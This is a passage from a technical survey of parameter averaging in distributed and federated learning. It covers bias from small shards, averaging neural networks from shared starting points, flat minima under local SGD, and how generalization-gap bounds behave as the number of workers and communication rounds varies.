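$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\bar w - w^*\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|w_{\text{pool}} - w^*\|^2} = 1 + \kappa\rho\Big(1 - \frac 1K\Big) + O(\kappa^2).$$

The factor $\rho$ depends on the loss and the noise. It is 1 for least squares and between 0.9 and 1.83 for the other combinations that Rosenblatt and Nadler list. The ratio no longer approaches 1, no matter how large the shards are.

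Rosenblatt and Nadler describe the loss as growing linearly with the number of workers, which is true when the total amount of data is fixed, because more workers then means smaller shards. With $N$ examples in all, $\kappa = dK/N$, and for least squares the extra error is about $d(K-1)/N$. If each new worker instead adds a shard of $n$ examples, $\kappa$ stays the same and the extra error levels off.

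They work out a case with a million examples and 100 parameters. Least squares can use up to 991 machines before the averaged model's squared error exceeds the pooled model's by more than 10%. That figure comes from an approximation. An exact limit from Dobriban and Sheng (2018), in *Distributed linear regression by averaging*, replaces it with

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\bar w - w^*\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|w_{\text{pool}} - w^*\|^2} \approx \frac{nK - d}{K(n - d)},$$

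which allows about 910 machines. The loss grows faster than linearly as the shards shrink towards $d$ examples, at which point it becomes infinite.

Least squares is unbiased here, so all of this loss is variance. In effect, each worker uses up $d$ examples fitting its $d$ parameters, so averaging has $K(n-d)$ examples left, while pooled training has $nK - d$. If splitting the data multiplies the variance by more than $K$, dividing it by $K$ through averaging doesn't fully undo the increase.

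The generalization gap hardly registers the difference. For ten workers with 1,000 examples each, 200 parameters and noise of variance 1, the formulas of Dobriban and Sheng give:

| Model | Training risk | Population risk | Gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker models (mean) | 0.8000 | 1.2500 | 0.4500 | 0.2500 |
| Averaged model | 0.9845 | 1.0250 | 0.0405 | 0.0250 |
| Pooled model | 0.9800 | 1.0204 | 0.0404 | 0.0204 |

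The averaged model's excess risk is 22.5% higher than the pooled model's, while their generalization gaps differ by about 0.2%. The test losses differ by only 0.45%, because most of each loss comes from noise that no model can predict. Dobriban and Sheng conclude that averaging hurts prediction much less than parameter estimation.

Averaging loses more accuracy with nonlinear models than with linear ones. Rosenblatt and Nadler simulated logistic regression and an exponential regression model with 50 parameters. At small and moderate shard sizes, averaging had considerable extra error with these models but little with linear ones.

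### A vanishing gap at the wrong model

Shamir, Srebro and Zhang (2013), in *Communication Efficient Distributed Optimization using an Approximate Newton-type Method*, constructed a problem in which bias dominates however many workers take part. The model is a single number $w$, the examples $z$ come from a standard normal distribution, and the loss is

$$\ell(w; z) = \lambda\Big(\frac{w^2}{2} + e^w\Big) - zw .$$

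The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss curves. Since $z$ is zero on average, the population risk is $\lambda(w^2/2 + e^w)$, which is lowest at $w^* = -0.567$. A worker whose examples have mean $\bar z_k$ solves

$$w_k + e^{w_k} = \bar z_k/\lambda .$$

Take $\lambda = 1/(10\sqrt n)$. The right side is then normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If the right side is 10, the worker's model is 2.1, because the exponential limits how far $w$ rises. If the right side is $-10$, the exponential is negligible and the model is $-10.0$. The workers' models therefore average about $-3.3$, far below the optimum. Adding workers only brings $\bar w$ closer to $-3.3$.

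Shamir and colleagues prove that for any $\lambda$ below $1/(9\sqrt n)$, the averaged model's excess risk is at least of order $1/(\lambda n)$ for every $K$. For pooled training, it is at most of order $1/(\lambda nK)$. They conclude that averaging gives no benefit over using only one machine's data.

The gap nevertheless falls exactly as $1/K$. Apart from a term that depends only on $z$, the loss is a Bregman divergence between $w$ and the parameter that minimizes the loss on $z$, so the $1/K$ identity for such losses applies. Numerical integration gives the expected losses below, in units of $\lambda$. They are the same for every shard size, since $\lambda$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. (The loss can be negative here, but only differences matter.)

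| Workers | Training risk | Population risk | Gap | Population risk, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −29.5 | 29.1 | 58.6 | 29.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.33 | 5.39 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Limit | 5.37 | 5.37 | 0 | 0.73 |

As the number of workers grows, the averaged model's training and test losses both converge to 5.37, while the lowest possible risk is 0.73. With 1,000 workers, the gap is a thousandth of a single worker's, but the test loss is seven times that of the pooled model, so a small gap does not mean that the test loss is low.

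Averaging can still reduce the excess risk by a constant factor, even though its rate is no better than a single worker's. In the table, averaging cuts the excess risk about sixfold, from 28.4 to 4.6, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the first hundred workers. For much smaller $\lambda$, the reduction is only about threefold.

This result is compatible with the bound of Zhang and colleagues, whose constants contain high powers of $1/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ stays at 0.01 while the shards grow from 100 to 10,000 examples, the bias shrinks from 2.7 to 0.07. Bias remains a problem when $\lambda$ shrinks as the data grow. Shamir and colleagues point out that this is common, because $\lambda$ often comes from a penalty on large parameters that people reduce as they collect more data. The subsampling correction reduces the bias but does not remove it. With $r = 1/2$, it moves the expected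 model from $-3.3$ to about $-1.8$, still well short of $-0.567$.

### More parameters than examples

When a worker has fewer examples than parameters, ordinary least squares has no unique solution, so the worker needs a rule for choosing one. This rule usually introduces bias.

The lasso adds a penalty on the absolute size of the parameters, which sets most of them to zero and shrinks the rest. All workers shrink in the same direction, so averaging their models gains almost nothing, as Lee, Liu and colleagues (2015) explain in *Communication-efficient sparse regression*. They have each worker undo the shrinkage before sending in its model, by adding a correction computed from its prediction errors. If only $s$ of the $d$ parameters are nonzero, the largest error in any parameter is then at most of order

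$$\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{nK}} + \frac{s\log d}{n}.$$

The first term is the pooled rate and the second is the remaining bias. Ignoring constants, the bias is the larger term with more than $n/(s^2\log d)$ workers, or about 40 for $n = 10{,}000$, $d = 20{,}000$ and $s = 5$. In simulations, the corrected average was about as accurate as a pooled lasso until the number of workers passed a threshold. The plain average was much worse.

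It can also be worth accepting more bias to reduce variance. *Data splitting improves statistical performance in overparameterized regimes* (Mücke, Reiss and colleagues, 2021) studies workers that each fit their shard perfectly, using the shortest parameter vector that does so. For a fixed total amount of data, the paper's bound has a bias term that grows as $\sqrt K$ and a variance term that falls as $1/K$. Splitting the data improves the test loss up to some number of workers.

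An invented example shows how large the improvement can be. The setup has 1,000 data points, 1,100 independent standard normal inputs, noise of variance 1, and a true parameter vector of squared length 4. The pooled model fits all the noise and has an excess risk of 10.5. Splitting the data between two workers lowers the excess risk to 2.1, but with ten workers it rises to 3.3. A model that always predicts zero would have an excess risk of 4. Pooled ridge regression with the best penalty reaches about 1.7, so splitting helps here only because the pooled model is unregularized.

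Tepavčević and colleagues tested averaging on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A pretrained network turned each image into 512 numbers, and the workers trained small classifiers on these. The workers had 32,768 examples in total, and the server trained its own model on another 8,192. The server averaged all the models, weighting each by its number of examples.

As the number of workers rose from 2 to 512, the accuracy of an averaged classifier with one hidden layer fell from 85.6% to 80.7%. With 512 workers, each had only 64 examples, and the server's own model was 3 percentage points more accurate than the average. Including the workers' models therefore made the result worse, even though they were trained on four times as much data in total as the server's. A linear classifier lost about as much accuracy. Tepavčević and colleagues did not measure the bias in these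 experiments, and they note that incomplete optimization or poorly aligned parameters may also have contributed to the loss for the classifier with a hidden layer.

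## Neural networks: shared starting points and flat minima

Averaging networks with hidden layers raises a problem that linear models do not have. Two networks can compute the same function with differently arranged parameters, and averaging those parameters may produce a different function.

Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, whose output is

$$f(x) = \max(0, ux) + \max(0, vx).$$

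With $u = 1$ and $v = -1$, the output is $|x|$. With $u = -1$ and $v = 1$, the hidden units swap roles and the output is still $|x|$. Averaging the two networks' parameters gives $u = v = 0$, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. If the task is to predict $|x|$ under squared loss with standard normal inputs, both original networks have a loss of 0 and the averaged network has a loss of 1.

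This could not happen with a convex loss, because the loss of the averaged model would be at most the average of the individual models' losses. Measuring the generalization gap would not reveal the problem, because a network that outputs zero whatever data it was trained on has an expected gap of zero.

### A shared starting point

Swapping the two hidden units of one network before averaging would solve the problem in this example. But a layer with 200 units has $200!$ possible orderings, and nothing makes two networks that start from different random parameters arrive at the same one. Starting all workers from the same parameters is simpler.

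McMahan and colleagues tested how starting parameters affect averaging by training two digit classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 200 units. Each network made 20 passes over its own 600 MNIST images, about enough to begin overfitting. They measured the loss of weighted averages of the two networks on the full MNIST training set. Averaging produced a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, the equal-weight average had a significantly lower loss than the better of the two networks.

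Together, the two networks trained on only 1,200 of the 60,000 images, so this loss is close to a test loss and the improvement over the workers' models is real. The experiment didn't include a network trained on all 1,200 images, so it doesn't show whether splitting the data made the result worse.

A shared random start was enough only for small networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of a network from the same starting point on the same data, but in different random orders. They measured the error along the straight line between the two copies. For LeNet, a small digit classifier, the error rose by less than a percentage point. For ResNet-20, an image classifier that reaches 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, it rose to the level of random guessing, about 10% accuracy with ten classes. The larger networks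 they tried behaved the same way.

The outcome changed when the copies separated later. Frankle and colleagues trained one network for some number of steps, copied it, and trained the copies to the end. If the split came after 3% of training for ResNet-20, or 20% for the larger ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photo collection, the error along the line between the copies rose by less than 2 percentage points. They also tested whether this was because the copies had less time to drift apart. Giving the copies a full training schedule after the split made no visible difference for ResNet-20 or another network, VGG-16.

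Networks trained from different starting points are usually also connected by paths of low loss, but these paths are curved and do not pass through the networks' arithmetic mean. Averaging requires low loss on the straight lines between the models. FedAvg's rounds help somewhat with this, because only the first round starts from random parameters and every later round starts from a partly trained model.

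### A few exchanges, and one merge at the end

Occasional contact during training can have the same effect. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning*, trained image classifiers on 16 or 32 workers without a server. In each of 300 rounds, a worker had a 0.2 probability of exchanging models with one random peer, which works out to about 60 exchanges. At the end, they averaged all the models once.

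Just before the merge, the communicating workers did about as poorly on test data from all the shards combined as workers that had never communicated. Averaging the communicating workers produced a model far more accurate than the individual workers, while averaging the isolated workers produced one with an accuracy close to zero.

Part of the gain arises because the workers held very different mixtures of classes, so no worker alone could be expected to classify every class well. But averaging the isolated workers' models failed even though their data varied just as much.

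Zhu and colleagues call a set of models mergeable if some weighted average of them has a loss no higher than the same weighted average of their losses. Every set meets this definition as written, because all the weight can go on one model. The condition is informative when the weights are equal, as they were in the final merge.

A pretrained model can also serve as the shared start. In model merging, people take one pretrained network, fine-tune copies of it separately, often for different tasks, and average the results. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, analyze this with stability, the same tool that gave the $1/(nK)$ bounds. If $K$ models each take $H$ steps on $n$ examples, their bound on how far the merged model moves when one example changes is

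$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar w - \bar w'\|^2 \le \frac{16\,\eta^2 H}{n}\,\big(\sigma^2 + 3b\,\zeta^2\big),$$

where $b$ is the batch size, $\sigma^2$ measures the gradient noise, and $\zeta^2$ measures how much the tasks differ.

Training for more steps fits each task better but makes the merged model less stable, so Li and colleagues expect an intermediate number of steps to be best. The bound does not fall with $K$, even though replacing one example changes only one model and moves the average only $1/K$ as far as it moves that model. The bound also grows only linearly with $H$. For nonconvex losses, linear growth can hold only while $\eta\alpha H$ is small, because later steps can otherwise multiply earlier changes.

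Li and colleagues tested the predictions on 20 image classification tasks. The individual models did well on their own tasks, but the merged model's accuracy across all the tasks fell steadily as the number of merged models rose from 6 to 12. Each added model brought a new task, so this is not evidence about adding workers that share a task. The step size mattered even more, because a shared pretrained start is of little use if the models then move too far from it. With a step size of 0.01, ten times the standard setting, every merge of ResNet-18 models collapsed.

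### Flat and sharp minima

When the models do lie in one low-loss region, a short calculation gives the benefit of averaging. Expand the population risk around $\bar w$ to second order. The first-order terms cancel, because the workers' deviations from their own mean add up to zero, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K L(w_k) - L(\bar w) \approx \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^K (w_k - \bar w)^\top\, \nabla^2 L(\bar w)\,(w_k - \bar w).$$

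The matrix $\nabla^2 L$ of second derivatives, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Averaging helps most when the workers are spread out in directions where the loss curves sharply upward. This fits a plot by Zhu and colleagues of the loss around 16 workers, in which the workers sat on a ring of high loss around a low centre.

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly around it, so that the Hessian's eigenvalues are small, and sharp if the loss rises steeply. A common argument for preferring flat minima is that the test loss has roughly the same shape as the training loss but is slightly shifted. If the shift is 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100, the test loss at the sharp training minimum is $\frac12 \cdot 100 \cdot 0.1^2 = 0.5$ above its own minimum, compared with 0.005 at a flat minimum with curvature 1.

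The calculation for $\bar w$ compares models at a single moment. A separate claim is that repeated averaging steers training towards flatter minima than ordinary SGD reaches. If so, the averaged model could outperform a model trained on the pooled data as well as the individual workers' models.

### Post-local SGD

The claim arose because spreading SGD over many machines makes the combined batch at each step very large, and large batches often lower test accuracy. Many papers call this loss of accuracy "the generalization gap", but it differs from population risk minus training risk.

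*Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD* (Lin, Patel and colleagues, 2018) proposed a remedy called post-local SGD. The workers average after every step until the step size first drops, halfway through training, which is equivalent to large-batch SGD. They then switch to $H$ local steps between averagings, starting from a shared model that is already well trained. For ResNet-20, this switch comes long after the point when, according to Frankle and colleagues, separately trained copies can be averaged.

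The test accuracies below are percentages averaged over three runs. All methods processed the same number of examples, with batches of 128 per worker.

| Network and dataset | SGD, 2 workers | SGD, 16 workers | Post-local, 16 workers, H = 16 | Post-local, 16 workers, H = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.63 | 92.48 | 92.80 | 93.02 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.89 | 95.43 | 95.94 | 95.76 |
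| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 68.84 | 68.17 | 69.24 | 69.38 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 79.78 | 79.31 | 80.28 | 80.65 |

With 16 workers, post-local SGD beat ordinary SGD by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. It usually beat the small-batch runs too, but by a smaller margin. On ImageNet, the gain was 0.3 points with a combined batch of 4,096 and almost zero with 8,192.

In the earlier digit experiment with support vector machines, the averaged model had a smaller gap because it fit the training data worse. A slightly worse fit also explains most of the reduction here when the gap is measured by accuracy. Lin and colleagues report a training loss of about 0.01 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with either method, but training accuracy was 100% for large-batch SGD and 99% for post-local SGD with $H = 16$. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore about 7.5 points for large-batch SGD and 6.2 for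 post-local SGD, and the lower training accuracy accounts for about 1 point of the difference. Post-local SGD also had higher test accuracy, whereas the averaged support vector machine did worse than the pooled one on new data.

Lin and colleagues also found smaller Hessian eigenvalues after post-local SGD, which means a flatter minimum. They suggested that the local steps help by adding noise, since each worker computes its gradients from a batch $K$ times smaller than the combined one.

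### How local steps strengthen the drift towards flat regions

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?*, worked out what this noise does over a long time. A small example contains the main mechanism. Let the training loss be

$$\hat L(x, y) = \tfrac12\, h(x)\, y^2 .$$

The loss $\frac12 h(x) y^2$ forms a valley. Its floor is the line $y = 0$, where every point is a minimum, and $h(x) > 0$ is the curvature of the walls at position $x$. The gradient along the valley is $\frac12 h'(x) y^2$, which is zero on the floor, but gradient noise keeps moving the model off the floor. The displacement $y$ is positive as often as negative, but $y^2$ is never negative, so the steps along the valley always go towards smaller $h$, where the valley is flatter.

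Suppose the workers average after every step, with a combined batch of $B$ examples and gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2/B$ in the $y$ direction. For small step sizes, the variance of $y$ settles at $\eta\sigma^2/(2hB)$, and the mean movement along the valley is

$$\Delta x \approx -\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{4B}\cdot\frac{h'(x)}{h(x)}$$

per step.

With local steps, each worker uses a batch of $B/K$, so the variance of its gradient noise is $K$ times larger. During a round, its squared distance from the valley floor grows towards $K$ times the former value. Averaging cancels most of the displacement in $y$, because the workers' noise is independent. It does not cancel the movement along the valley, because all the workers move towards the flatter part. Averaged over a round of $H$ steps, the drift is larger than with ordinary SGD by the factor

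$$1 + (K-1)\,\psi(2h\eta H), \qquad \psi(s) = \frac{e^{-s} - 1 + s}{s}.$$

The function $\psi$ rises from 0 for very short rounds to 1 for very long ones. For different numbers of workers, the factor is:

| $2h\eta H$ | 4 workers | 16 workers | 64 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 24 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 14.5 | 58 |

Because of this drift, an individual worker's expected training loss at the end of a long round in this valley is about $K$ times that of the averaged model.

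Gu and colleagues derive the same effect for general smooth losses whose minima form a connected surface. They describe the model's position $\zeta$ on that surface by a stochastic differential equation, which combines a steady drift with random motion:

$$d\zeta = P_\zeta\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt B}\,\Sigma_\parallel^{1/2}\, dW \;-\; \frac{1}{2B}\,\nabla^3 \hat L[\hat\Sigma]\,dt \;-\; \frac{K-1}{2B}\,\nabla^3 \hat L[\hat\Psi]\,dt\Big).$$

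$P_\zeta$ keeps the model on the surface. The first term is random wandering, driven by the gradient noise $\Sigma_\parallel$ along the surface. The second is the drift of ordinary SGD towards smaller curvature. In this term, $\hat\Sigma$ is the remaining noise with each component divided by the curvature in its directions. The third term appears only when workers take local steps, and $\hat\Psi$ is $\hat\Sigma$ with each component multiplied by the matching value of $\psi$.

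When rounds are very long, the two drift terms add up to $K$ times the drift of ordinary SGD with the same combined batch. A single worker training on batches of $B/K$, with the same step size and number of steps, has this same drift. The averaged model follows the drift more closely than that worker does, because averaging reduces the random wandering.

### When the effect appears

One unit of time in the equation corresponds to $1/\eta^2$ training steps. Gu and colleagues prove that SGD with local steps stays close to SGD without them over a shorter span of about $1/\eta$ steps. With $\eta = 0.01$, these scales are 10,000 and 100 steps. The effect therefore appears only in long training, and the approximation is accurate only when the step size is small. The number of local steps must be large enough for $\psi$ to matter, but if it is too large, the workers leave the region where the equation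 describes them.

The experimental results were consistent with these conditions. Gu and colleagues started from networks already trained by SGD and continued with the step size that was best for SGD. Local steps then raised test accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with $H = 750$, and by 0.3 points on ImageNet with $H = 26$. The advantage disappeared at large step sizes, and in some runs local steps did worse than SGD for the first few epochs. Raising SGD's step size did not replicate the benefit of local steps, because it increases the random wandering along with the drift, and SGD's test accuracy remained about 2% behind.

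The theory also helps explain an older disagreement about whether the benefit lasts. Ortiz and colleagues found on ImageNet that it usually vanished after the next drop in step size, and they suspected that it was always short-lived. But they had kept $H$ fixed, so a tenfold drop in step size would also reduce $2h\eta H$ tenfold. With 16 workers, reducing $2h\eta H$ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the drift factor from 6.5 to 1.7. When Gu and colleagues increased $H$ after the drop, the improvement remained.

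The effect of adding workers depends on what stays fixed. With the same step size, local batch size and number of steps, test accuracy rose with the number of workers, but larger groups also processed more data. In another series of experiments, Gu and colleagues scaled the step size with the number of workers and kept the number of passes over the data fixed. Using more than 16 workers on CIFAR-10, or more than 256 on ImageNet, did not raise accuracy, and using fewer lowered it unless they retuned $H$.

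All the workers in this study drew from one shared training set, so the results concern averaging, not splitting data into private shards. The idea that stronger drift improves test accuracy is a hypothesis, and Gu and colleagues state that their analysis does not prove a difference in test accuracy between the two methods. The convergence theory of Zhu and colleagues covers a different regime, since it requires a step size above $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the smoothness constant.

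### Pushing the workers apart

If wide valleys are desirable, one can look for them directly. Dimlioglu and Choromanska (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Distributed Training for Collaborative Flat Optima Recovery in Deep Learning*, add a force that pushes each worker away from the average. At each communication, worker $k$ makes the update

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + (\bar w - w_k)\left(a - \frac{b}{\|w_k - \bar w\|}\right),$$

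where $a$ is the strength of the pull towards the average and $b$ the strength of the push away from it.

If we treat $\bar w$ as fixed, a worker at distance $r$ from it moves to distance $(1-a)r + b$. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, a worker at distance 1 moves out to 1.4, and one at distance 10 moves in to 9.5. The distance settles at $b/a$, which is 5 in this example, so by choosing $a$ and $b$ the user sets in advance how wide a valley the workers must fit into.

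They compared the method with synchronous training, which averages gradients at every step and so amounts to pooled training. They also ran synchronous training with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer that looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Test errors on CIFAR-100, in percent, were:

| Network | Workers | Synchronous SGD | Synchronous SAM | Push and pull |
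|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 21.29 | 20.82 | 20.59 |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 21.26 | 21.14 | 20.77 |
| PyramidNet | 4 | 19.18 | 16.50 | 16.87 |
| PyramidNet | 8 | 19.10 | 16.68 | 16.74 |

The averaged model clearly beat ordinary synchronous training while using a quarter of the communication. Doubling the number of workers made little difference. But pooled training with SAM did about as well on PyramidNet, so a model can get most of this benefit without local steps or separate workers.

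In a ResNet-18 run without the push, the workers were nearly identical to their average by the end. With the push, they stayed spread over a region where the training error was about 0.03% throughout, and their average had a test error of 20.56%, compared with 21.50% without the push.

Dimlioglu and Choromanska also give a bound on the gap that they say shrinks as the valley gets wider. It applies to models drawn at random around the trained one. For $N$ training examples and valley width $r$, it is

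$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac d2\,(c - 1 - \log c) + \dfrac{D}{r^{1-\beta}} + \log\dfrac{NJ}{\delta}}{2(N-1)}},$$

where $J$ sets the number of candidate widths, $\delta$ is the failure probability, $D$ and $\beta < 1$ are constants, and $c \ge 1$ compares the spread of the random models with a spread fixed in advance. The middle term does shrink as $r$ grows. But $c$ may depend on $r$ as well, and its term contains the number of parameters $d$. For a network with 11 million parameters, a change in $c$ from 1 to 1.01 adds about 270 to the numerator. The bound is therefore sure to favour wider valleys only if $c$ does not grow with them.

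### How well flatness predicts the gap

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute the link between flatness and generalization. One reason is that rescaling a network can change its flatness without changing its predictions. Suppose a network outputs $p \max(0, qx)$ with $p$ and $q$ positive, and that its loss is $\frac12(pq - 1)^2$. Both $p = q = 1$ and $p = 10$, $q = 0.1$ are minima that give the same function, so their generalization gaps are identical. The Hessian's eigenvalues sum to $p^2 + q^2$, which is 2 at the first minimum and about 100 at the second.

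Flatness may still be informative about networks trained in similar ways, since training does not rescale layers arbitrarily. Dimlioglu and Choromanska tested this on CIFAR-10 by comparing how networks ranked by sharpness with how they ranked by the difference between validation and training error. For networks trained on one machine, one sharpness measure, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, ordered about nine in ten pairs correctly. For networks trained by four workers, it ordered 74% of pairs correctly with data augmentation and 59% without, compared with 50% for guessing. Several other standard measures also became much less reliable.

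They did better with a measure of their own, the average distance one can move from $\bar w$ towards the workers before the training loss doubles. It ordered 81% of pairs correctly with augmentation and 74% without, and came second among the eight measures in both cases.

These correlations cannot show that flatness causes the smaller gap. Experiments that change the training method are stronger evidence, and adding the push lowered the test error. Weakening the pull, even to a strength of 0.0001, did not have the same effect, because the workers still drew together without a push. But the push changes the whole course of training as well as the width of the valley, so these experiments are better evidence that the method works than that flatness is the reason.

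## Does communicating more often widen the gap?

One reason to average less often, according to the flat-minima account, is that workers that take many local steps drift towards flatter regions. Another is that, in several theoretical analyses, the generalization gap grows with the number of rounds $R$, even when each worker's data and total number of steps stay fixed.

This is surprising, because more frequent averaging lowers the training risk and brings the result closer to pooled training. For convex losses, the stability bound depends on the total number of steps, $T = HR$, not on how often the workers average.

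But a lower test loss can come with a wider gap. In the problem that Shamir and colleagues constructed, the average of fully trained models ends up far from the optimum. If ten workers instead average after every step, with step sizes that shrink to zero, they reach the pooled minimum. Numerical integration gives these expected losses, in units of $\lambda$:

| Ten workers | Training risk | Population risk | Gap |
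|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging once, at the end | 1.7 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Averaging after every step | −2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |

Frequent averaging widens the generalization gap by 7% but halves the test loss. A wider gap is therefore no reason to communicate less unless the test loss rises too.

### How one worker's data reaches the others

The exact $1/K$ identity for one round holds because replacing an example changes only one worker's model. With a second round, all $K$ workers start from the altered average and compute their gradients at slightly different points than they would have without the replacement, so all the models change. These changes have a common cause, so averaging does not cancel them. The leave-one-out expansion still holds, but it now has to include the example's effect on every later model on every worker.

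Barnes and colleagues avoided this difficulty by studying a substitute for the gap. Write $\bar w^{(r)}$ for the averaged model after round $r$, and $\hat L^{(r)}$ for the average loss on the examples that the workers used in that round. The substitute is

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big[L(\bar w^{(r)}) - \hat L^{(r)}(\bar w^{(r)})\Big].$$

Given the model at the start of a round, each worker's new model depends only on its own new examples, so the one-round argument applies and gives the factor $1/K$. But the substitute measures how each intermediate model performs on its newest data, while the generalization gap concerns the final model and all the training data.

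### A bound with two terms

Chor and colleagues bounded the gap itself. In their setting, each worker passes over its shard once, one example per step, so a round uses $H = n/R$ examples per worker. The loss is a Bregman divergence $D_F(w, z)$, and $F$ is smooth with constant $\alpha$. Their bound is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] \le \frac{1}{K^2R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_{k,r} \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{nK^2}\sum_{r=1}^{R-1} b_{r+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in \text{round } r}\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\nabla F(z'_{k,i})\|\,\big\|w_{k,r}^{(i)} - w_{k,r}\big\|\Big].$$

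Here $w_{k,r}$ is worker $k$'s model at the end of round $r$, and $w_{k,r}^{(i)}$ is the same model trained with example $i$ replaced by a fresh draw. The term $\gamma_{k,r}$ is the expected gap of worker $k$'s round-$r$ model on that round's examples alone, after averaging the model over all earlier data. The number $b_{r+1}$ is the sum of the step sizes in later rounds, with extra weight on steps that could amplify a change.

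The first sum covers an example's effect in the round that uses it, and the second covers its effect on later rounds. With a single round, the second sum is zero, leaving the exact $1/K$ identity.

Chor and colleagues observe that the bound can grow with $R$, but the true gap need not. Take the Gaussian mean again, where an SGD step is $w \leftarrow (1 - 2\eta)w + 2\eta z$. Each step shrinks every worker's model by the same factor, so it makes no difference whether the server averages before the step or after it. The final model is the same for every $R$. For ten workers with 100 examples each, $\eta = 0.01$, and one-dimensional data with mean 0 and variance 1, the values are:

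| Rounds | Actual gap | Substitute for the gap | Two-term bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0017 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.0037 | 0.0078 |
| 100 | 0.0017 | 0.0040 | 0.0085 |

The bound rises almost fivefold while the model stays the same. Each later step shrinks the effect of an early example, which reduces the gap. The second sum should subtract this reduction, but the proof takes absolute values and adds it instead. The substitute also more than doubles, because shorter rounds test each model on fewer and more recent examples.

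Chor and colleagues also compare the two extremes, averaging once and averaging after every step. Averaging once divides a typical worker's bound, of order $1/\sqrt n$, by $K$, giving $1/(K\sqrt n)$. Averaging after every step is SGD with a batch of $K$ examples, whose usual bound is of order $1/\sqrt{nK}$, which is $\sqrt K$ times larger. In the Gaussian example, both bounds apply to the same model.

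The regression experiment is better evidence. Ten workers with 500 examples each fitted a linear model with ten inputs to an artificial dataset, in one pass with $\eta = 0.01$. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the measured gap and the bound both rose with $R$, while the training risk generally fell. The timing of averaging can matter here because how much a step shrinks the model depends on the inputs, which differ between workers. The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, because its proof, like that of the exact $1/K$ identity, does not carry over to linear prediction.

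### Fresh data in every round

In their 2024 paper, Sefidgaran and colleagues extended the analysis to general losses and training methods. Each of the $R$ rounds uses a fresh $1/R$ of every shard, possibly in several passes. The total number of steps stays the same as $R$ varies.

One of their results is a PAC-Bayes bound, which compares the distribution of trained models with a prior, a distribution that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. Here there is a prior for each worker and round, and it may depend on the averaged model at the start of the round. Let $D_{k,r}$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of worker $k$'s round-$r$ model and its prior, averaged over the starting model. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the gap averaged over the randomness of training is at most

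$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k,r} D_{k,r} + \log\big(\sqrt{2n/R}\,/\,\delta\big)}{2n/R - 1}}.$$

The bound depends only on the mean of the divergences, so some workers can overfit in some rounds if the other divergences are small enough to keep the mean low. But the bound has no explicit factor of $1/K$, so for the same mean divergence, the guarantee is the same with ten workers as with a thousand.

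Part of the bound's growth with $R$ does not come from learning. If the workers ignore their data, every divergence can be zero. Even then, with 100 examples per worker and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound rises from 0.17 for one round to 0.49 for ten, because the denominator counts only the examples that one worker uses in one round.

To gain from having more workers, Sefidgaran and colleagues apply the rate-distortion method they had used for one round, with a coarse copy of each worker's model in each round. If $I_{k,r}$ is the information that the copy carries about the examples of its round, given the starting model, then

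$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g] \le \tau\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_{k,r} I_{k,r}}{nK}} + \Delta,$$

where $\tau$ is the sub-Gaussian parameter of the loss and $\Delta$ the allowed distortion. At a fixed distortion, dividing the data among more rounds raises this bound only if the copies from all the rounds together carry more information.

### The contraction factor

For support vector machines (SVMs), the information can be bounded explicitly. With inputs of length at most $\rho$, weight vectors of length at most 1 and margin $\theta$, the expected margin gap is, up to a constant factor, at most

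$$\frac{\rho}{K\theta}\sqrt{\frac{\log(nK^{3/2})}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R}L_r}, \qquad L_r \le q^{2(R-r)}\log\max\Big\{\frac{K\theta}{\rho\,q^{R-r}},\, 2\Big\}.$$

The bound falls with $K$ and rises with $R$. How fast it rises depends on the contraction factor $q$. If a worker runs the same round with the same batches from two different starting models, the resulting models are at most $q$ times as far apart as the starting ones.

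Averaging divides an error in the copy of one worker's model by $K$, and each later round multiplies the error by at most $q$. If $q$ is below 1, errors from early rounds have more time to shrink, so the copy of an early model can be coarser and carry less information than the copy of a late one. If $q = 1$, the errors may not shrink, and all rounds count equally.

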